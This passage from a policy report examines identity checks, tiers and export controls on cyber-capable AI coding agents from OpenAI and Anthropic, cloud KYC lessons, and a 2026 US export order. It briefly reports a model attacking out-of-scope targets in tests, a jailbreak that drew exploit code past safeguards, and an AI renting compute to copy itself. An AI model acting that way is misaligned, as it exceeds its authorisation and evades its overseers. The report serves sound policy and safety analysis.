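Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions for Red. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Daybreak isn't available in every region. After correcting a technical fault in its identity checks, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

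An organisation applying to OpenAI first fills in an intake form, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organisation's contact to confirm that the business is what it claims to be. If that succeeds, OpenAI decides whether the organisation is suitable for Blue, Red or both. It may ask about the applicant's security skills and planned work, but it describes the evidence it may ask for much more loosely than Anthropic does. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic has also chosen Persona for its identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*.

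OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders who might not be able to afford the service. The intended users include state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

#### Switching it on

Daybreak is off by default, even after a customer is approved. For customers who use Codex with a ChatGPT login, the owner of the organisation's workspace enables Daybreak for particular staff, who each then turn it on in the app before making a request. For the API, an owner enables Daybreak for a specific project, and the customer's software must use that project's key and request Blue or Red. If anyone skips a step, the standard safeguards usually apply.

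The settings keep the looser safeguards away from staff who don't need them and from software that serves the organisation's customers. They also limit the damage from theft, since a stolen key might unlock Daybreak only if it came from an enabled project.

OpenAI suggests that new customers test their access by asking the agent for a working demonstration of a known flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. The test should run only on the customer's own machine. If the customer has the right access, the agent may write an exploit and show that it fails against the repaired version. A customer who lacks that access may get a refusal and an offer to build a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw.

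#### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. It expected to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026), but in early December they still needed separate approval. By default, customers must send API requests to the model from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI also requires single sign-on for everyone in Red.

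The extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber is hard to justify by the model's skill alone. OpenAI puts both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra in Critical, the highest risk category of its safety framework, yet ordinary customers can use Astra with standard safeguards. Irregular, a security lab that tested both models, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The more important difference is probably that GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer requests.

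OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. This kind of training might prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which customer checks can't. In a test inspired by that incident, the company gave the model a difficult task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it added safety instructions. The result is encouraging, but a real client's network gives the model many more ways to exceed its authorisation than a test with a few deliberately vulnerable services.

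#### No work for outsiders

OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and doesn't let approved organisations pass their access on to customers. Its earlier rules, in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, had the same restriction. Security companies that serve clients need the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which started in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the program initially let these companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services.

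### The two schemes compared

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, for organisations | Red, for organisations |
| Most restricted level | Specialized Access | GPT-6 Cyber, within Red |
| Strongest models in the lowest tier | Yes, for defensive work | Yes, but with standard safeguards |
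| Limit on users | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | Administrators choose from approved staff |
| Target review time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | Depends on the review |
| Outside help with the review | Persona for identity, US government for Specialized | Persona for businesses |
| Records of use | Kept by default, with some exemptions | Separate arrangement needed for zero data retention |
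| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Partner programme |

### A five-person firm applies

Suppose five people run a penetration-testing firm that they registered two years ago. A hotel chain wants them to test its booking system. The firm wants a coding agent to look for flaws, try to exploit them and find out how far an intruder could get.

The firm needs Anthropic's Red Team Access. A Team subscription might suit a business of this size, but it qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm opens an account in Claude Console with an email address at its own domain. One of the five applies for the whole firm. She shows her passport and enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

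The firm has no accreditation and no credit in the CVE catalogue, so it uses the route for smaller firms. It links to its entry in the business register and to a web page about its services, and sends two testers' certificates and a redacted report from a job last spring. If the firm had a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw, it could have submitted that alone instead.

The firm must also attest to its security controls, such as background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing connections. These are routine at a bank, but a five-person firm whose staff work on their own laptops may find them harder to provide than proof of skill.

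Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, and the firm may get Defense Access in the meantime. Even with Red Team Access, the firm can't start on the booking system, which belongs to a client, until it applies again to offer a managed service and is approved. In that application, it explains who operates Claude and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The review takes about a week. Anthropic approves the service rather than each client, so the firm shouldn't have to apply again for its next customer.

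The administrator then creates a separate workspace, adds the testers, turns off API keys and switches on access. Everyone with administrator rights counts towards the limit of 75, which a firm of five won't reach. Before the test begins, the firm gets the hotel chain's written permission, with a list of the systems the firm may attack. Claude can do much of the testing, but the firm's staff must review the results, and the hotel chain may not prompt the model or see its raw output. If Anthropic meets its targets, the first test starts about three weeks after the application.

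OpenAI offers a less certain route. The firm could apply for Daybreak as a business, but even Red wouldn't cover this job. OpenAI allows approved customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which sounds like penetration testing. However, it also defines internal work to exclude security services that an organisation offers to others, so the firm would be unwise to rely on the more general rule about permission.

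The firm would have to join OpenAI's partner programme instead. It fills in an interest form and waits to hear whether its work is a good fit. If so, it builds and tests the service with OpenAI's engineers. As in Anthropic's managed services, the partner's staff operate the model and the client receives the outcome. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include logging, human oversight and defined limits on what the partner may test, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

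OpenAI doesn't guarantee a place in the programme or a timetable. Its partners include large companies such as Akamai. A firm of five may struggle to get the same attention, although OpenAI says it also works with specialist firms. If the firm can't get in, the hotel chain could hire an existing partner or ask for Daybreak access for its own staff. The testers could still use OpenAI's ordinary models for tasks that the standard safeguards allow, such as reviewing code.

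### What the companies verify and what they take on trust

Both companies can be fairly confident about who the five testers are. A passport and a selfie connect the applicant to a real person, and a business register confirms that the firm exists. Anthropic can check certificates with the bodies that issued them. It has less reason to trust a redacted report, because the firm chose which job to show and may have blacked out the details a reviewer would need to check it.

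The hotel chain's permission is harder to check, though without it a penetration test is a crime. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody authorises each test in advance, and asks testing firms to describe their service and show past work. Neither AI company says that it contacts a system's owner before an agent attacks the system. A dishonest firm could therefore pass every identity check and then attack a company that never hired it.

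Stored data would help Anthropic investigate afterwards. The data could show which systems the agent attacked and what it took, and Anthropic could then ask the firm for its contract. But an authorised test and a break-in may involve the same actions, so the data alone might not give Anthropic a reason to ask.

Software can enforce some of the other promises. A workspace in Claude Console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. When an individual registers a physical key with OpenAI, the company checks signed information from the device about its make and model. OpenAI can also reject API requests to GPT-6 Cyber that come from an unregistered network address.

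Customers run their own background checks and control their own staff laptops, and the AI company mostly has to take their word for it. A false statement gives Anthropic or OpenAI grounds to end access, but losing access would hardly worry a front company set up for a single operation.

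## What can be learned from how cloud providers limit abuse?

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, dealt with anonymous misuse long before AI companies did. Anyone with a payment card can rent a server within minutes and use it to send spam, mine cryptocurrency or attack another network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google check few of these customers closely and mostly rely on restricting what a new account can do. They loosen the restrictions as the customer pays bills and causes no trouble.

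### Small quotas for new accounts

A new cloud account comes with quotas, which cap how many processors, servers and other resources it can use at once. Customers can ask for higher quotas, and some rise automatically with use. Quotas are mainly meant to limit payment fraud. Providers usually bill after use, so somebody with a stolen card could run up thousands of dollars in charges before the card's owner notices. A quota limits that loss. It also protects honest customers from a programming mistake that would otherwise start a thousand servers.

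Quotas on graphics processors are tighter, because these chips are expensive and useful for mining some cryptocurrencies as well as for AI. Google doesn't let free-trial customers rent them, and the big cloud providers often give new customers an allowance of zero, so they have to request their first one. Mining on rented servers normally costs more than it earns, so it appeals mainly to people who don't intend to pay.

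There is little public evidence of how much abuse quotas prevent, but more of how cryptocurrency miners get around them. In January 2023, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a mining group that had opened more than 130,000 accounts on services with free trials or delayed billing, using software to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Other miners take over accounts whose owners already have generous quotas. When Google examined 50 recently compromised cloud servers in 2021, it found cryptocurrency mining on 86% of them. Still, a group that needs 130,000 accounts is getting very little from each, so the quotas probably made its mining harder.

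### Email that is off by default

Google Cloud blocks outgoing connections on port 25, the channel that mail servers use to deliver messages to one another. Amazon restricts the same channel by default, and Microsoft blocks it for most customers without an enterprise agreement. Few customers need to run their own mail server, and those who only want to send receipts or password reminders can use a specialised mail service. The default therefore removes an easy way to send spam while inconveniencing few customers.

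Amazon's mail service shows how a customer can earn more trust. A new account can send 200 messages a day, and only to addresses that the customer has verified. To get past these limits, the customer tells Amazon what kind of mail it plans to send. Amazon then watches how recipients react. It puts an account under review if about 0.1% of messages draw complaints, and may stop the account from sending at 0.5%.

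AI companies can copy the off-by-default setting, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, which stays off until an approved customer enables it. They can't easily rely on complaints. Someone who gets spam can report it with one click, and the report identifies the sender, but the victim of a break-in may not notice for months and usually doesn't know which AI model the attacker used. If an AI company raises an account's limits after three months without complaints, it may be raising them for an attacker whose victims haven't noticed yet.

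### Rules about targets and purposes

Cloud providers also have rules for penetration testing. Amazon lets customers attack their own rented systems without asking first, as long as the systems run on services it has listed. It forbids denial-of-service attacks, which could affect other customers, and requires advance approval for some other activities, such as running the servers that testers use to control machines they have broken into. Microsoft stopped requiring advance notice in 2017, but it still forbids denial-of-service tests and any access to other customers' data.

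These rules depend on who owns the target and how far the damage could spread, and hardly at all on the tester's credentials. A cloud company can enforce them fairly well because it knows who rents the system under attack. An AI company usually doesn't know who owns the target, but it could ask customers to prove that they control a website by placing a code on it, as issuers of website security certificates already do. This check would help when an agent attacks a live site, but not when an attacker develops an exploit on a private copy of public software.

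Microsoft checks customers before giving them access to a few AI features. Since 2022, it has required customers to apply to use facial recognition that identifies people, and it approves specific uses. It has a similar process for synthetic voices that imitate a real person. These checks are meant to prevent surveillance and impersonation, which don't require heavy use of the service and can't be predicted from a customer's payment history. Microsoft at first required applications for OpenAI's language models too. It later opened most of them to ordinary customers, but still requires an application from those who want weaker content filters or no human review of flagged prompts. The trusted-access programmes for coding agents follow much the same pattern.

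### Usage tiers on AI services

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sort their API customers into usage tiers, mostly by how much they have paid. Higher tiers allow more requests and tokens per minute, and usually more spending per month. The companies change the thresholds often, but they have been low. In late 2025, OpenAI's first paid tier required a $5 payment and allowed $100 of use a month. The second required $50 and a week's wait and allowed $500 a month. The highest required $1,000 and a 30-day wait and allowed $200,000 a month. Anthropic's four standard tiers at the time began at total credit purchases of $5, $40, $200 and $400.

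Tiers like these protect the company from unpaid bills and keep one customer from crowding out the rest. A person can reach the top tier of either system without telling the company anything about their work.

### Would a cap stop an attack?

The AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network gives a rough idea of how low a cap would have to be. The $85 attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 used up to 100 million tokens, or 85 cents per million. An attempt of that length was not certain to succeed.

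A bill of $85 would have fitted within the monthly limit of OpenAI's lowest paid tier in late 2025. An attacker who paid it would also have met the spending requirement for the next tier, which allowed five times as much spending per month. The cost is trivial compared with the possible gain, since the smallest ransom demanded by the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 was $75,000, enough to pay for almost 900 attempts at $85 each.

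A limit on speed would have to be strict as well. At 500,000 tokens a minute, an agent could use 100 million tokens in 3 hours and 20 minutes. To make the attempt take longer than the 20 hours a human expert would need, the company would have to allow fewer than about 83,000 tokens a minute. Programmers who run several agents at once would constantly hit that limit, and many attackers could wait a day.

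The company could instead cap the length of each run. In one documented phase of the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, the agent worked for one to four hours, so a one-hour limit would have interrupted it. But a harness can save the agent's notes in a file and give them to a new run, as honest users also do on long projects. The interruption would use some extra tokens and perhaps cause a few mistakes.

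A cap on parallel agents would hardly affect an attack on one company, because many of the steps must happen in order. For example, an intruder can't try a stolen password on the next machine before stealing it from the last. The cap would matter more to a group that targets dozens of organisations at once, because the group would have to attack them one after another or open more accounts.

People can get around all of these limits by opening more accounts. If an AI company allowed each account 10 million tokens a month, ten accounts at $8.50 each would be enough for the simulated attack. The people who tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models used more than 15,000 accounts. A cap therefore works much better when the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person. This gives the company a reason to check customers' identities even when it has no interest in their occupations.

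An attacker can also use an open-weight model instead. The same 100 million tokens would cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model got as far through the network as Opus 4.6.

### Heavy users are mostly not attackers

The ticket seller whose scanner flagged forty places in an image library may need more tokens than someone trying to break into its website, because the seller has to check all forty, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 on the short security tasks used to compare it with GLM-5.2, all of which both models solved every time. If checking each flagged place costs about the same, the ticket seller will spend around $600, or seven times the price of the simulated attack.

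Heavy use has many innocent causes, such as moving an old program to a new language or running agents overnight on a long list of bugs. Attackers are also rare, so a review of heavy users would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and it reviews the heaviest 1% of users. Even if half of the attackers were in that group, the reviewers would find 50 of them among 10,000 accounts, or one in 200, and miss the other 50.

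High usage is a better signal of distillation, or of an automated search for flaws in thousands of programs, than of a single break-in. To detect a break-in, reviewers can learn more from what the agent does than from how much it does. For example, trying the same stolen password on twenty machines uses few tokens, but it should concern a reviewer more than very high usage alone.

### KYC for computing power

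Some policy researchers have wanted cloud companies to go beyond quotas and identify their largest customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require this of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. They were concerned about the training of powerful new models. Under US export rules at the time, a Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could still rent them over the internet.

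The scheme would apply to customers whose total computation exceeded a threshold. Cloud providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate the total without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million, and adjusting it as training became more efficient. They expected the rule to affect only a handful of models at first.

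A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify its directors and owners and explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The cloud company would check the answers against government registers, watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include an unclear source of funding and a request for much more computing power than the leading models normally need.

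Egan and Heim argue that renting out computing power gives a government more control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after export, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and can see how much computing power that customer uses. The argument applies equally to a hosted coding agent.

Banking also offers lessons for cloud providers. US banks have to report large cash transactions, and when customers learned that the threshold was $10,000, some split their money into smaller amounts. Developers could split a training run in the same way. Cloud providers could catch some of them by sharing information, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Reporting rules also have to be enforced. Banks largely ignored them from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers.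 Prevention is also expensive, with financial institutions in the United States spending an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

Egan and Heim deliberately exclude customers who use a finished model from the scheme. They do warn, which is relevant to coding agents, that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for example to make copies of itself, and they want cloud companies to make sure that every customer is a genuine legal entity.

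### The American proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. It would apply to companies that rent out basic computing resources on which customers can run their own software, and to their resellers. The rule was meant to address a problem described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024): foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. If they rent through a foreign reseller that keeps poor records, investigators may never learn who they are.

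Each provider would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every customer. It would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and for any foreigner who controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it. The department let providers choose how to verify identities and decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it thought would be unduly burdensome. Providers would also need a procedure for legitimate customers who fail the check, and would tell the department each year how often they could not verify someone's identity. Providers with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption.

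Beyond requiring identification, the department could order providers to refuse or restrict service to customers from a country that many malicious users come from, or to a particular foreign person with a record of malicious use. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

#### Objections

When the department first asked for views in 2021, it received 21 comments. Many supported keeping records, and commenters generally supported verifying customers. Some thought the rule would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to clouds outside the United States. Most were concerned about the cost.

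The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was so wide largely because it didn't know how many resellers the rule would cover. It expected each identity check and its paperwork to take an employee 20 minutes on average, and it couldn't quantify the benefits. It considered exempting small companies but decided that this would give attackers an easy way around the rule. That worry is reasonable, since someone turned away by Amazon can try a small reseller, but small companies are also the least able to afford a compliance department.

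Another weakness of verifying only foreigners is that a provider has to decide who is foreign from details the customer supplies. A hacker abroad could give an American address and pay with a stolen American card. The department asked for comments on whether the information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

#### Where the law stands in late 2026

The 2024 proposal has never become law. Commerce hadn't issued a final version as of May 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and would gain from the rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 doesn't list it among the bureau's most important planned actions. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one that called for reports on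 AI training. He had issued the other, the basis for the identity checks, at the end of his first term.

The US Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, so a licence requirement for a chip doesn't automatically cover somebody who uses that chip from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still a bill in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

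A second, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported its introduction on 26 June.

The US Commerce Department has also added customer checks to its rules on chips. Since January 2026, companies seeking a licence to sell certain AI chips to China have had to show that they have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A further rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must therefore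 carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", according to the rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The November rule is aimed at companies that train or run AI on a large scale. It applies above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and someone who rents a few servers to break into a computer system is far below that.

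### From renting computers to using a model

Hosted coding agents are similar enough to cloud computing that some of its lessons apply. Resellers are a weak point for both, because a check by Anthropic or OpenAI does little if an intermediary sells access to anyone. Both also face customers who split their work between accounts or companies.

Egan and Heim could exempt almost every cloud customer from checks because the activity that worried them was so expensive. Training GPT-4 cost around 600,000 times as much as the $85 attack. No spending threshold would do the same for coding agents, since any threshold low enough to include the attacker would also include a large share of ordinary programmers. A company that wants to check only some of its customers has to choose them by the abilities they ask for, as the trusted-access programmes do.

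AI companies can usually see what their customers are doing, which gives them an advantage over cloud providers. Cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' data, and some sell services that make it technically impossible. Egan and Heim therefore had to rely on outward signs, such as the number of chips and how they were connected. Anthropic and OpenAI can read an agent's instructions and actions unless the customer has zero data retention or a similar arrangement, so they can often judge the work itself and reserve identity checks for ambiguous cases.

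A coding agent supplies much of the skill needed for an attack, whereas a hacker who rents a server brings the skill and the attack software, and can find a nearly identical server elsewhere. Refusing access to a coding agent may therefore do more to stop an unskilled attacker than refusing a server would, provided that the attacker can't get an equally good agent from somebody else.

The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered ordinary access to a model, because its definition requires that customers can run software they choose, and someone who only sends prompts can't. VOVE ID, however, thinks that companies offering models through an API could fall under it. A hosted coding agent is a harder case, because it may come with a rented computer on which it installs and runs whatever the customer asks for.

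## Can access be screened by nationality and export-control lists?

Exporters of sensitive technology have screened their customers by country for decades. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users for more than two weeks. Export screening is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a machine shipped to a known factory, because the agent may have millions of users and its developer usually doesn't know their citizenship.

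### How exporters screen their customers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on dual-use exports. An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, or what they will use it for.

The simplest check compares a customer's name with lists of restricted parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security points exporters to the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several government lists, including the bureau's own Entity List. A name check takes seconds, but it catches only people and companies that officials have already identified. A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary with another name.

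In September 2025, the bureau tried to close that gap with a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule adds listed owners' shares together, so it would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The government suspended the rule within six weeks, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

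Exporters also look at how the customer plans to use the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer who turns down routine training. Exporters can generally believe what the customer says unless they see a warning sign, in which case they must investigate. They may not avoid bad news by, for example, telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use.

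Exporters check whether a product fits the buyer's business, and this check carries over well to coding agents. A bakery that wants to develop exploits should worry an AI company as much as a bakery that orders lasers would worry an exporter. The AI company can also monitor how the customer uses the agent after the sale, unless the customer has zero data retention.

Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A laboratory therefore needs a licence to show a controlled design to an Indian visitor only if it would need one to send the design to India. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally determines which country applies, so an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of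 Britain is treated as British. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, green card holders, or people with refugee status or asylum in the United States.

### The earlier attempt to control hacking tools

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The controls covered the systems used to create and operate such software, and the technology for developing it. Members mainly wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

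Security researchers objected that their ordinary work involves the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's program often sends the company a working exploit to prove it. A team fighting a break-in may need to send details of the attack to colleagues in other countries within hours, but a licence can take weeks. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the wording for the United States, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". She founded Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws.

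The US government proposed export controls on intrusion software in 2015 but dropped the proposal after hundreds of critical comments. In 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks. American controls took effect in March 2022, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence, with stricter rules for countries that raise security concerns and for some government customers. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

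The rule took more than eight years to go from its first wording to a version that defenders could work with. The final version still considers a customer's country, together with the type of customer and the intended use.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

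Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to privately impose a new licence requirement on a single company. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner and a product that had been free of export controls.

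#### The stated reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation he cited applies to a defined set of countries, so it gives no obvious reason to exclude a Canadian or a Dane.

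The immediate cause was a jailbreak in which Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

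#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all releases of advanced models.

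Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own older Haiku 4.5. If that is right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 could still use other models to do everything Amazon's researchers had uncovered.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but outside experts supported it. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, judged that it showed routine defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*. Moussouris believed that no other outside expert had read the report, so the letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, but the signatories could judge what other models could do.

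The government never made a comparable technical case in public. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to request the evaluations behind the order and to ask whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026).

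### Why Anthropic switched off the models for everyone

The order applied only to foreigners, so in principle Americans could have kept their access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A typical account gives the company an email address, a payment card and an internet address, none of which establishes citizenship. In these records, a French engineer in Chicago looks much like an American one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would leave that engineer's access in place, so the company would still risk penalties.

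Business customers are harder still to screen, because Anthropic may never see the individual user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that a foreign employee could reach the models through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes on requests. Suppose an American bank's software sends questions from 5,000 employees to Claude through a single API key. Anthropic sees one American customer, and only the bank could find out which employees are foreigners.

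Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for a photo ID in April 2026, but most users had not been checked, and a photo ID often doesn't show whether the order bars its holder. American states issue driving licences to foreign residents, so a licence doesn't prove citizenship. Someone with a foreign passport may still be allowed access, because they may have a green card or asylum. To apply the order correctly, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from many people living in the United States.

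With more time, Anthropic could have readmitted people who showed a US passport. Its new privacy policy allowed it to collect images of identity documents, and PixelMind AI, a little-known website, inferred from this that Anthropic was preparing to do so. The inference is weak because the policy was due to take effect on 8 July, a week after the models returned, and Anthropic had other uses for such images.

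Mythos 5 had so few customers that Anthropic could ask each one about its staff. But many of these organisations employ foreigners, as does Anthropic. Rozenshtein warned that a control covering Anthropic's own employees could bar some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

### What customers lost, and how the order ended

Customers got no warning. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find and redirect every system that called it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

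On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of more than 100 organisations in the United States to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained unavailable.

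With this list, the government largely stopped screening individuals by nationality and instead based access on whether officials trusted the organisation. A Canadian who worked for an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a Canadian power company could not.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. He cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Two things had changed since 12 June:

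- Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.
- Anthropic had promised closer cooperation. It would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

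It is unclear how much the lifting depended on the promises. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model worldwide.

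The new classifier also inconvenienced customers by flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos and must use the more restricted model. International Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

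### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Fable 5's users send it text and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website.

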